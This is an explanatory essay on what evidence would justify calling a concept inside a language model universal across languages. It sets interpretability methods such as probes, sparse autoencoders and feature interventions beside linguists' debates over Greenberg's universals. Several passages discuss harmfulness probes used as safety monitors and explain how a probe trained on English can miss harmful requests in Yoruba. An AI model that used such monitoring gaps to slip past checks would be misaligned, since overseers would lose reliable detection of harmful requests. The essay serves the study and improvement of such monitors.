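# What evidence would justify calling a concept inside a language model universal across languages

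## What the claim means and how concepts are read inside a model

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Most models learn from many languages. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how these models work internally, ask whether a model has one internal representation of a concept such as "plural" or "harmful request", or a separate one for each language. Some call the shared representations universal. Linguists have used the same word for about sixty years to describe properties common to human languages, and have argued throughout about what evidence justifies calling a property universal.

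Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its chatbot. Its engineers collect a few hundred harmful and harmless requests in English and record the numbers the model computes internally while processing each one. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using those numbers. The probe works well in English, so the company also turns it on for users who write in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. The probe's training data contained no Yoruba, but the engineers expect it to work because they believe the concept "harmful request" is universal inside the model. If they are wrong, the probe may miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones, and a team that reads only English may not notice.

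The case is invented, though close to current practice. Google runs probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Probes are attractive because they save money. The model already computes the numbers a probe reads, so the probe is the only extra expense, whereas using a second language model to check every request could double the bill. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, fit a harmfulness probe on English alone and apply it unchanged to nine other languages, including Swahili and Amharic. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) includes Yoruba, and retrains an English-only probe on 6,000 examples in each of ten languages.

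### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that Balani and Panda examine, has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which researchers think the model encodes a concept.

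The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break it into two claims: when several concepts are present together, their vectors add up, and a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. They regard the hypothesis as well supported for some concepts but cite counterexamples to the idea that it holds for all.

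The commonest kind of probe takes the hypothesis at its word. It computes

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+c)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction, $w\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along that direction, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training means choosing $w$ and $c$ so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The engineers then set a threshold and act on any request that scores above it. They also have to decide where to look. Balani and Panda take the activation at the last token of the request; the simplest probe in the Gemini work averages over all tokens. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) the researchers train this kind of probe on English and apply it as it stands to low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text for a model to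 learn from.

The formula makes it possible to see what has to carry over from English to Yoruba. Imagine that the model encodes a Yoruba request exactly as it encodes the English one, except for a constant shift $s$ that marks the language. Then

$$w\cdot(x+s)+c=(w\cdot x+c)+w\cdot s$$

and every Yoruba score moves by the same amount, $w\cdot s$, before the squeezing. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones in Yoruba. But if $w\cdot s$ is a large negative number, all of them fall below the threshold that the engineers chose for English, and the probe never fires. A new threshold would repair this. It would be no help if harmfulness in Yoruba lay along a direction at right angles to $w$, because then the score would carry no information about harmfulness whatever the threshold.

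### Features and interventions

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought of and labelled, so researchers need another tool to discover which concepts a model has. Individual neurons (single positions in the list of numbers) are poorly suited to this because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

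A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a vector that is the same for every input. Each $v_i$ is a unit vector in a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry is active on this input, which is zero for almost all entries. The error, $\varepsilon(x)$, is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Training keeps the error small and the number of active entries low. Interpretability researchers usually call these entries features. For the Spanish sentence "los perros duermen" ("the dogs sleep"), the sum might contain one feature for dogs, one for the plural and one for Spanish. If the same plural feature is also active on the English sentence, the model has a shared feature for the plural, at least in those two sentences.

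Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of more than 400 autoencoders, explains that an autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find. Researchers label its features afterwards by collecting passages on which a feature is active and looking for what they have in common. A feature that is active on "hot cakes" and "knock their socks off" gets the label "idioms". The label is a guess from examples, so if the examples are all English, it has support only in English. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, then checked that it could also reconstruct activations from other languages. Without that check, much of what the model computes about Yoruba could end up unlabeled in $\varepsilon(x)$. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025)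 use a related tool with 30 million features that leaves the same kind of remainder, which they say they cannot interpret.

To test whether a feature has any effect, researchers intervene by changing it and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Removing feature $i$ replaces $x$ with $x-f_i(x)\,v_i$. Adding it gives $x+\alpha v_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and swapping it for feature $j$ gives $x-f_i(x)\,v_i+\alpha v_j$. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of each. The company's model Claude was going to end the second line of a couplet with "rabbit", after a first line ending in "grab it". Subtracting the "rabbit" concept made the line end in "habit", and injecting "green" made it end in "green". Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, but it answered Sacramento after the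 researchers swapped the Texas concepts for Californian ones.

Researchers can also make a swap across languages by taking a feature from an English prompt, inserting it while the model processes a French one, and checking whether the French output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

### Four readings of "language-universal"

"Language-agnostic" is the more common term in the technical literature. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) uses it for representations that encode content independently of the language, so that similar concepts in different languages end up at nearby points. Anthropic uses stronger terms, "conceptual universality" and a kind of universal "language of thought". Each of these terms can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

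The most modest claim is that a feature is active in many languages. Researchers test it with parallel text, which is the same content in several languages. They compute an overlap score for two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activates 40 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 of these are the same, the score is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5. Some features are active on almost any text, so Lindsey and colleagues compare this score with the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Even a high score doesn't show what the shared features respond to. Some might respond to a brand name spelled the same way in both versions.

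The company with the Yoruba users instead needs one probe that can read the concept in every language. Suppose a model encodes harmfulness along one direction in English, $u_{en}$, and along an unrelated one in Yoruba, $u_{yo}$. A probe trained on both languages can set $w=u_{en}+u_{yo}$ and score well in each, even though the model shares nothing between them. This may be acceptable for a company that wants a working detector, but it is weak evidence of a shared concept. A stricter test is to train the probe only on English and then test it on other languages.

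Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the concept. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would treat its success as a source of hypotheses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't yet show that the model represents it there. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses supports a stronger claim, but only that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that this is *the* mechanism, or that the effect would extend to new ways of getting round refusals. By the same reasoning, an intervention tested in English and French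 supports a conclusion only about those two languages. A model could also use a concept in every language but through a different direction in each, so that the languages share the behaviour without sharing a representation.

The strongest claim is that the finding would also hold in languages nobody tested. This is an inference from a sample of languages to the rest, so measuring activations cannot establish it directly, and its strength depends on how the researchers chose the sample. The claim is also ambiguous until they say which of three things linguists already distinguish they mean: a rule without exceptions, a strong tendency or an if-then pattern.

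A language-universal concept is one that a model represents and uses in the same way in every language of a stated set. To be checkable, the definition has to cover both representation and use, and name the languages. An experiment could refute the claim that a concept is universal across English, French and Chinese, but if no set is stated, it is unclear which language would count as a counterexample. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) similarly calls for companies to publish versioned lists of the languages they support, with quality and safety results for each, instead of making broad claims of multilingual support.

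### Two populations of languages

The stated set can come from the languages a model learned from or from all human languages. Brinkmann and colleagues study Llama-3-8B, which learned mainly from English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. Multilingual BERT, an older model, covers about 100. Our World in Data, drawing on the 2026 edition of the catalogue *Ethnologue*, counts more than 7,000 living languages. Twenty-three languages are about a third of one per cent of that total, and 100 are less than one and a half per cent.

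The smaller population has no sharp boundary. Developers list the languages they support, but text scraped from the web includes passages in many others, and a model "trained on English" has usually seen some of them. Even collections meant to hold a single language can be slightly mixed. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, audited the non-English collections used in their main analysis and found up to 0.1 per cent English. So whether Yoruba belongs to the population for a given model may be a matter of degree, and the company in the example would need to find out how much Yoruba the model had seen.

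If a jointly trained network uses the same feature for several languages, that is a fact about the network and doesn't show that the feature is common to human languages. All the languages pass through the same parameters, capacity is limited, and one plural feature takes up less of it than 23 separate ones. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, describe multilingual training as forcing words from different languages into one space. Suppose we made a copy of English with every token replaced by an invented one, then trained a model on the original and the copy together. The model might well share features between the two, but this would teach linguists nothing about human language. The absence of a shared feature doesn't rule out a universal property either, since a property common to all human languages could be missing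 from a model's treatment of Yoruba merely because the model saw too little Yoruba.

Zhou and colleagues try to get around this by comparing models that each learned a single language and have no parameters, vocabulary or training text in common, so joint training cannot explain what the models share. The similarities might come from the structure of languages or from the world that their speakers all talk about. Zada and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They note that almost every supposedly universal rule of language has counterexamples, and they attribute shared meaning to people's interactions with one another and with a common world.

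Researchers disagree about how much models share concepts across languages. Lindsey and colleagues and Brinkmann and colleagues argue that models have concepts common to many languages, though they allow that English may have a privileged place. Others think the supposedly language-neutral space is organised around English, and *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) answers "everywhere". Linguists are also divided between those who expect human languages to share a common design and those who think languages vary much more deeply than the proposed universals allow.

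## Universals and diversity in the study of human languages

Much of the linguists' argument goes back to the 45 universals of grammar that Joseph Greenberg proposed in *Universals of Language* (1963). He drew many of them from a sample of 30 languages: seven from Europe, seven from Africa, nine from Asia, two from Oceania and five from the Americas. The sample includes Yoruba but not English, and covers less than 0.5% of living languages. Greenberg mostly chose languages he already knew something about or had an adequate grammar for, and he admitted that the sample was biased. He thought a statement true of all 30 had a fair chance of being true of all or nearly all languages, but he called his conclusions tentative.

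### Word order and number

More than half of the list concerns word order. In Japanese the verb comes last, so "Hanako ate an apple" is "Hanako ga ringo o tabeta", or roughly "Hanako apple ate" ("ga" and "o" mark the subject and the object). "From Tokyo" is "Tōkyō kara". Linguists call "kara" a postposition because it comes after its noun, unlike the English preposition "from". According to universal 4, languages with the normal order subject-object-verb have postpositions "with overwhelmingly greater than chance frequency".

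All 11 subject-object-verb languages in the sample have postpositions, compared with three of the other 19. If word order and postpositions were unrelated, the chance that all 11 would be among the sample's 14 postpositional languages would be about 1 in 150,000. This calculation assumes that the 30 languages are independent, which overstates the evidence. Hindi and Kannada, for example, belong to different families, but their speakers have been neighbours for thousands of years. Researchers who re-test Greenberg's universals now try to correct for such connections. Greenberg also knew of exceptions outside the sample, including Persian and Amharic, which have the verb last but use prepositions.

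Greenberg suggested a reason for the pattern. In many languages, words like "behind" come from nouns like "back". Where possessors come first, as in "the house's back", the word that comes to mean "behind" already follows its noun. Possessors tend to come first in languages where objects come before verbs. A National Academies memoir of Greenberg presents this explanation as typical of his approach, which was to find universals by examining languages from around the world and then explain them by what people use language for and what they can easily say and understand.

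Universal 34 is about grammatical number. English has a singular and a plural, "king" and "kings". Sanskrit also has a dual, for exactly two: "rājan" is one king, "rājan-au" two kings and "rājan-as" three or more. A few languages also have a trial, for exactly three. Greenberg proposed that no language has a trial unless it has a dual, and none has a dual unless it has a plural. A language could have or lack each of the plural, dual and trial, which gives eight possible combinations. The universal rules out four of them, such as having a dual but no plural.

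### Four kinds of universal

Greenberg allowed no exceptions to the rule about the dual, whereas he stated the rule about postpositions as a strong tendency. Both have the form "if a language has X, it has Y", but other universals on his list have no condition attached. Evans and Levinson, in *The myth of language universals* (2009), lay out the resulting types in a two-by-two table. Greenberg's list has an example of each:

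| | Absolute: no exceptions | Statistical: a strong tendency |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | Pronouns distinguish at least three persons and two numbers (universal 42) | The subject comes before the object (universal 1) |
| **Implicational** | If a language has a dual, it has a plural (universal 34) | If a language has subject-object-verb order, it has postpositions (universal 4) |

A single language can refute an absolute universal. Greenberg proposed, as Universal 3, that languages with a normal word order of verb, subject, object always have prepositions. Before his book appeared, he learned at a congress in August 1962 that Papago, spoken in Arizona and Mexico, has this order but uses postpositions. It was too late to revise the chapter, so he added a note at the end.

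A statistical universal can have exceptions. Coos and Siuslaw, two languages of Oregon, have the object before the subject, but this doesn't refute Greenberg's universal 1 because he wrote that the subject "almost always" comes before the object. To challenge the universal, a linguist would have to show that the pattern disappears in a better sample, or that shared ancestry and contact between languages explain it.

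Evans and Levinson side with the linguist Matthew Dryer, who thinks absolute universals are the worse kind to look for, even though they are easier to refute. Perhaps half a million languages have existed, and fewer than two per cent of them are alive. The only example of a rare type of language may have died out unrecorded, so the absence of known exceptions is weak evidence that none are possible.

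### The case for diversity

Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson, who have both done long fieldwork on little-known languages, argue that hardly any properties are common to all languages (the table's top left cell). Greenberg's universal 42 is doubtful, for instance, because many languages lack third-person pronouns. They estimate that fewer than a tenth of the world's languages have a good grammar and dictionary, and almost every new description brings surprises. They were writing against Noam Chomsky's idea of Universal Grammar, which holds that children are born with knowledge of a design common to all languages.

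One of Evans and Levinson's examples is about sounds. Linguists long believed that any language with syllables like "awl", a vowel followed by a consonant, must also have syllables like "law", a consonant followed by a vowel. In 1999 Gavan Breen and Rob Pensalfini described Arrernte, a language of central Australia, as having no syllables that begin with a consonant. Evans and Levinson conclude that the supposed universal is only a strong tendency. They add that children learn Arrernte without difficulty, so an inborn rule against such a language can't exist.

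The example is less secure than they suggest. In a commentary published with the article, Andrew Nevins points out that a quarter of Arrernte words begin with a consonant when people say them on their own. Breen and Pensalfini suppose that each of these words has a hidden vowel at the start, so the evidence against the universal depends on vowels that nobody pronounces in those words. Nevins thinks the language's stress pattern makes sense without them.

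Another example concerns phrases. English speakers show that words belong together by putting them side by side, as in "the woman's dog". In Thalanyji, an Australian language, "the child chases the woman's dog" can be:

*Kupuju-lu kaparla-nha yanga-lkin wartirra-ku-nha*

In one Australian language, a sentence can have the order "child dog chases woman's", with the verb between the dog and its owner. A listener knows that "dog" and "woman's" go together because both words end in *-nha*, which marks the object. Evans and Levinson argue that case endings like this are one way of showing which words belong together, and that nesting phrases inside larger phrases is another. Many linguists had assumed that all sentences are built by nesting. Evans and Levinson also cite reports that speakers of Warlpiri, another Australian language, usually change the word order when asked to repeat a sentence.

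Their most important example about concepts involves space. Many languages have words for the left hand and the right hand but no way of saying that one object is to the left of another. Where an English speaker would say that a book is to the left of the window, speakers of most of these languages say that it is north of the window, or whatever the compass direction is. Evans and Levinson cite experiments in which people also remembered locations in the terms their language uses. They take this as evidence against an inborn "language of thought", a phrase Anthropic has since borrowed for what its models may share across languages. The example also shows that two people can succeed at the same task while relying on different concepts. Speakers of either kind of language can find the book, but a translator who has only the English sentence can't supply "north" without knowing which way the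 room faces.

Evans and Levinson accept that languages resemble one another, but they think the similarities arise because people with similar minds and needs keep arriving at similar solutions. Universal 4 is an example. Postpositions often develop from verbs, and a verb that already follows its object can become a postposition without moving. On this view, we should expect strong tendencies with a few exceptions.

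### Universals at a deeper level

Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, look instead for universal properties in the underlying analysis of sentences, which need not be visible in the order of the words. Evans and Levinson quote Chomsky defending his practice of proposing a general principle after studying one language. He reasoned that since any child can learn any human language, a principle that children must already have in order to learn one language is common to all languages.

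Mark Baker gives an example in his commentary, proposing that in every language the verb combines with its object before the pair combines with the subject. This is easy to see in English, where "ate the meat" forms a unit and "the baby ate" doesn't. It also fits languages like Japanese, where the object comes right before the verb. In Irish the subject usually comes between the verb and the object, but in clauses without tense marking it comes first and the verb and object stay together, so Baker treats the usual order as the result of moving the verb. Word order is little help in Mohawk, but speakers can merge an object with the verb, to say something like "the baby meat-ate", and they can't merge a subject in the same way to say "baby-ate the meat".

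Baker estimates that the rule is valid for well over 90 per cent of known linguistic diversity. A language in which speakers can say "baby-ate the meat" but not "meat-ate" would count against it. Generative linguists also took seriously a proposal that some languages, such as Dyirbal in Australia, work the other way round, but Baker reports that evidence from Inuit and other languages went against that proposal. He says he knows of no counterexample to the rule that has been investigated by a research community that includes people open to abstract analysis. This condition makes his claim harder to refute than it looks, because linguists who reject such analysis could not produce a counterexample on their own.

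David Pesetsky has better evidence that looking below the surface can reveal what languages share. English speakers put question words at the front ("Who did John see?"), while Chinese speakers leave them where the answer would go ("Zhangsan saw who?"). Tlingit, a language of Alaska with fairly free word order, seemed to have no special position for question words, because they turn up in various places. Seth Cable suspected that it did have one. He found that anything before the question word is always the topic of the conversation, and that a sentence with the question word after the verb can't be understood as a question like "Who did John see?" Both facts make sense if Tlingit has the same special position for question words as English.

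Pesetsky says that Julie Legate found the same position in Warlpiri, along with other signs of phrase structure. If she is right, free word order is poor evidence that a language lacks phrases, which weakens the argument from Thalanyji. Somebody would still have to run the same tests on Thalanyji to find out whether it has phrases.

Generative linguists also dispute what makes something a counterexample. "Where did John say that we had to get off the bus?" can be a question about the bus stop. If we change "that" to "whether", it can only be a question about where John was speaking. Chomsky explained such facts by a limit on how far a question word can move. Evans and Levinson object that the limit doesn't work the same way in Italian or Russian. Robert Freidin answers with a 1978 paper by Luigi Rizzi, who argued that Italian has the same limit but that a different kind of clause boundary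 counts towards it. Freidin holds that a puzzling sentence can never refute a principle by itself. A critic has to offer an explicit grammar for the language and show that its rules break the principle. Rizzi also took part in the 2009 exchange. According to Evans and Levinson's published response (2009), he thinks typologists are wrong to prefer descriptions that stay close to the surface.

Daniel Harbour applies the abstract approach to the dual and the plural, using two yes-or-no properties of a group. A group is *atomic* if it has exactly one member, and *augmented* if some smaller group inside it has the same value for atomic. One king is atomic and not augmented. Two kings are neither, because the only smaller groups inside a pair are single kings. Three or more kings are not atomic but are augmented, because they contain a pair. English grammar uses only the first property, to separate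 "king" from "kings", while Sanskrit uses both. A language needs both properties to single out pairs, and with both it can also express the singular and the plural. Greenberg's rule that a dual requires a plural follows from this.

The same two properties explain an odd fact about Hopi, a language of Arizona. To say "these two ran", Hopi speakers combine the plural word for "these" with the singular form of "ran". In Harbour's account, the plural "these" means "not atomic" and the singular "ran" means "not augmented", and only a pair fits both. This is the best argument for abstraction in the exchange, because two simple properties account for both Greenberg's universal and a pattern that nobody had in mind when he stated it.

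### The cost of abstraction

In their response, Evans and Levinson agree that scientists in every field look for regularities beneath the surface, and they accept that some generalisations about grammatical number are sound. They doubt that Harbour's account of the plural works for groups of more than three. Their main complaint is about abstraction. They argue that the more a theory relies on things nobody can observe, the more it should explain, and they think generative linguists have kept adding such things without explaining enough. They say, for example, that the attempt to explain diversity by a small set of inborn switches, set differently for each language, has failed.

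The original article has two examples of how a universal can become untestable. One starts from the fact that in English, "John saw him" can't mean that John saw himself. Generative linguists proposed a universal principle to explain this, but in many languages, including Old English, a sentence of this form can have that meaning. A defender of the principle can reply that these languages have two pronouns that sound the same, one meaning "him" and one meaning "himself". Sometimes independent evidence supports this. But if the only reason to believe in the second pronoun is that the principle requires it, the analysis assumes what it was supposed to test.

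The other example is recursion, the nesting of a phrase inside another of the same kind. Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in 2002 that recursion was the one part of the language faculty found only in humans. Daniel Everett then reported that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, doesn't have it. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that the language faculty is a toolkit and that no language has to use every tool. Evans and Levinson point out that a missing tool can never refute this claim, and that linguists can add any unexpected tool they discover to the kit.

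Generative linguists can fairly respond that the claim "languages vary enormously" is also hard to test. Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff ask what the variation is enormous compared with. They invent languages that people could conceivably speak but don't, such as one in which no sentence has more than two meaningful parts and another made of melodies. They argue that real languages look much more alike when compared with these invented ones.

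Two linguists can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a universal holds because they are making claims at different levels. Charles Hockett noted this problem in Greenberg's volume. In Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, all the word stems that can take endings take the same ones, so stems do not divide into nouns and verbs. But whole words, with their endings, show a very similar division. The claim that all languages distinguish nouns from verbs is therefore false of Nootka stems but may be true of Nootka words. Hockett also warned that linguists can always save a universal by refusing to call the exception a language.

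The rule about the dual raises the same difficulty. Evans and Levinson offer Nen, a language of New Guinea, as a counterexample. Its basic verb stems refer to two, and a single suffix covers both one and three or more, so these verbs have a dual but no separate plural. Harbour replies that looking at only one part of a language is misleading. In Kiowa, a language of Oklahoma, the word for "hair" distinguishes only two from any other number, although the grammar as a whole distinguishes more. Whether Nen is an exception depends on whether the rule applies to each part of a grammar or to the whole language, and a linguist has to decide that before looking at Nen.

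Researchers who study language models have to make the same decision. Suppose they say that a model represents the plural in the same way in English and Yoruba. If they mean that one feature is active in both languages, then Yoruba plurals that fail to activate it count against them. They could then retreat to a more abstract claim, that the two representations are the same apart from some transformation. Let $x_i$ be the model's activation for an English sentence and $y_i$ its activation for the Yoruba translation. The claim might be that there is a matrix $M$ such that

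$$Mx_i = y_i$$

for every pair. The model in the earlier example computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. As long as there are no more than 3,584 pairs and the English activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a matrix that fits every pair perfectly is certain to exist. This would be true even if the Yoruba activations were random numbers, so the perfect fit would be no evidence at all.

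The researchers can test the abstract claim by fitting the matrix to many more pairs than that and then using it to predict the activations for new Yoruba sentences. They should give up the claim if the matrix does no better than one fitted to mismatched sentences. If it does much better, they have learned that the Yoruba activations can be calculated from the English ones, which is a weaker result than finding the same feature in both.

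## The case that models hold concepts shared by all their languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) looked for grammatical structure shared across languages in an early model that fills in missing words. Grammarians draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart. The researchers looked for a matrix $B$ such that $\|Bh_i-Bh_j\|^2$, computed from the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words, came close to the number of links between them. When they fitted the matrix to ten languages and tested it on an eleventh, it placed 70 per cent of the links correctly on average, compared with 77 per cent for a matrix fitted to the eleventh language itself and 53 per cent for one fitted to a copy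 of the model with random weights in its layers. Links of the same kind, such as verb to subject, also clustered together across languages, although the matrix was fitted without labels for the kinds of link. Chi and colleagues concluded that such models learn "certain linguistic universals". They acknowledged that their 11 languages were not representative of human languages, and that their method could not show whether the model used the structure they had found.

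The newer evidence comes from models that write text, and much of it involves interventions. It supports the view that a model's first layers turn the words of a particular language into concepts, its middle layers work with those concepts, and its last layers turn the result back into words. Supporters expect the first and last layers to differ from language to language, but they claim that the middle layers have one representation of "plural" or "large" for all languages.

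### One circuit in three languages

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, supply the next word of *The opposite of "small" is "*. They also gave it French and Chinese versions of the prompt, which share no words with the English one or with each other.

The researchers traced the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier. Its features approximate the calculation that turns activations at one layer into changes at later layers, so researchers can see which features raise or lower which others. A set of features that work together to produce an output is called a circuit.

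In French, the model receives "contraire" ("opposite") in several pieces and first has to reassemble it. The reassembled word activates features for opposites, which also respond to opposites in other languages. Other features respond to the smallness of "petit". At the last token of the prompt, the features for opposites change which tokens the model attends to, and attention carries information from one token to another. Features for saying something large then become active. Meanwhile, a separate group of features represents the language, and some of these respond to an opening quotation mark in French text. The "large" features and the French features together lead the model to predict "grand". In English and Chinese, the middle of the process is much the same, but the language features are different.

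Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But an active feature may have little effect on the answer, and only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to stay in the simplified diagrams of all three circuits.

The researchers then changed one part of the sentence at a time. First they changed the operation, replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. Next they kept the original operation and replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. Finally they replaced the features that track the language, and the model answered the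 original question in the new language.

These results are hard to explain if the model has a separate circuit for each language. Features from an English prompt should then have no effect on a Chinese one, or should push the model towards English words. Instead, they changed the meaning of the answer but not its language. The synonym features also needed about the same strength, roughly four times their normal level, to take over in all three languages. If they fit Chinese poorly, Chinese should have been harder to change.

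The need for such a strong intervention also weakens the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their level on the synonym prompt itself, which put the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. The transcoder does not capture how the features for opposites redirect attention, so the researchers had to infer that step, which takes the model from "small" to "large".

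Lindsey and colleagues also found that English has advantages over the other languages at the output. The shared "large" features tend to promote the English words "large" and "big" directly, while for French and Chinese more of the effect passes through additional features for saying "large" in that language. The English quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing other features that would hold back the English word. They describe English as the default output of a multilingual system. These findings are compatible with a shared concept of largeness, although the route from the concept to the word is shorter in English.

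Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same circuit for two languages when both use the same grammatical process. In a case study of English and Chinese, covering two tasks and both monolingual and multilingual models, they found evidence that it does.

### How much is shared

A chosen example might be unusual, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured overlap on ordinary text. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and computed the overlap score for each pair of languages at each layer. Their measure counts a feature if it is active anywhere in a paragraph, so long paragraphs tend to overlap more than short ones whatever their topics, which is one reason for the comparison with unrelated paragraphs.

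Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle, as the three-stage picture predicts. Anthropic reports that the share of common features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model, and it treats the result as evidence of "conceptual universality". The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which identical spellings are unlikely to explain because those pairs don't share a script. The measurement covered three languages, all with enormous amounts of text online.

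Brinkmann and colleagues covered more languages but a narrower range of concepts. They studied grammatical concepts, such as number, gender and tense, in the 23 languages that Aya-23-8B supports, 15 of which are Indo-European. Their sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked every word's grammatical properties in the same format for every language. They trained a separate probe on the model's middle layer for each concept in each language, then estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's answer and kept the top 32.

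If the model represented the plural separately in each language, the lists for French and Turkish should have little in common. In fact the overlap between languages reached 50 per cent for some concepts. For two lists of 32, that means about 21 features in common:

$$\frac{21}{32+32-21}\approx 0.49$$

The dictionary for Llama-3-8B has about 33,000 features, so two lists of 32 drawn from it at random would usually have none in common. A random draw is a weak baseline, though, because some features might contribute to almost any grammatical probe. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also compared different concepts, and found that pairs shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features on average. The figure for "singular" and "masculine" was 40.6 per cent, which makes sense because a single word often marks both, as the French pronoun "il" does.

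Most features on these lists were important in only a few languages, but a handful were important in nearly all of them. One was among the most influential features in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Although more than 90 per cent of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, it gave results similar to those of Aya-23-8B.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to see which ones the probes depended on. For Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent. So a small set of features common to many languages supplies most of the information that the probes use. The experiment tested only the probes, so it does not show how much the model itself relies on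 these features when it writes.

The mostly English dictionary may also bias the results, because it reconstructs the model's activations better in some languages than in others. On a scale where 0 is the model's performance with the activations wiped and 1 is its normal performance, the reconstruction scored 0.93 in English and French but 0.81 in Chinese. The dictionary therefore misses more of what the model does with Chinese. If what it misses includes features specific to Chinese, the study overestimates how much of the model's grammar is shared.

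### Changing the words of a translation

To see whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences while they altered a single feature. They might raise the plural feature during a translation about one scientist and check whether the result came out in the plural. They chose one feature each for tense, number and gender, and ran 64 examples in each setting. They used only English, French, German and Turkish so that they could check the translations themselves, and they left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it.

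Changing one feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. This is better evidence of a common concept than overlap is, because the same feature had the expected effect in more than one language. But for some concepts a single feature was often not enough. The researchers usually had to set features far above their natural levels, which sometimes made the model write nonsense or repeat a word indefinitely. They also had to adjust the level separately for different concepts and languages. If French and Turkish need different settings, the model may use the feature in both languages but in slightly different ways.

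Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's writing. They suggest that the model may use different representations to recognise a concept and to express it. Their method would also miss any concept that the model doesn't encode along a direction. They expect the shared concepts of a model like Llama-3-8B to be biased towards the way English handles them.

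Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used a different kind of swap, which transfers whole activations between translation prompts and needs no dictionary of features. Suppose the model has seen five Estonian words with their French translations, and now has to translate "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt". In separate runs, the researchers have it translate the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. They average its activations at the end of the Spanish and Polish words. Then they return to the Estonian prompt and replace the activations at the end of "seelik" with this average, from a middle layer onwards. If the experiment succeeds, the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill".

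None of the prompts used to compute the average contained any French. If the model represented "mill" in unrelated ways in different languages, averaging those representations would lose the concept, and the model could not produce the French word. To produce it, the model must represent the concept similarly in the languages of those prompts and be able to turn that representation into a word in another language.

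Körner and colleagues ran the experiment on 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as the output languages. In the main version, the average came from up to 42 language pairs and excluded English and both languages of the prompt being altered. They compared the result with an ordinary translation, which for "mill" would mean asking the model to translate the Estonian word for "mill".

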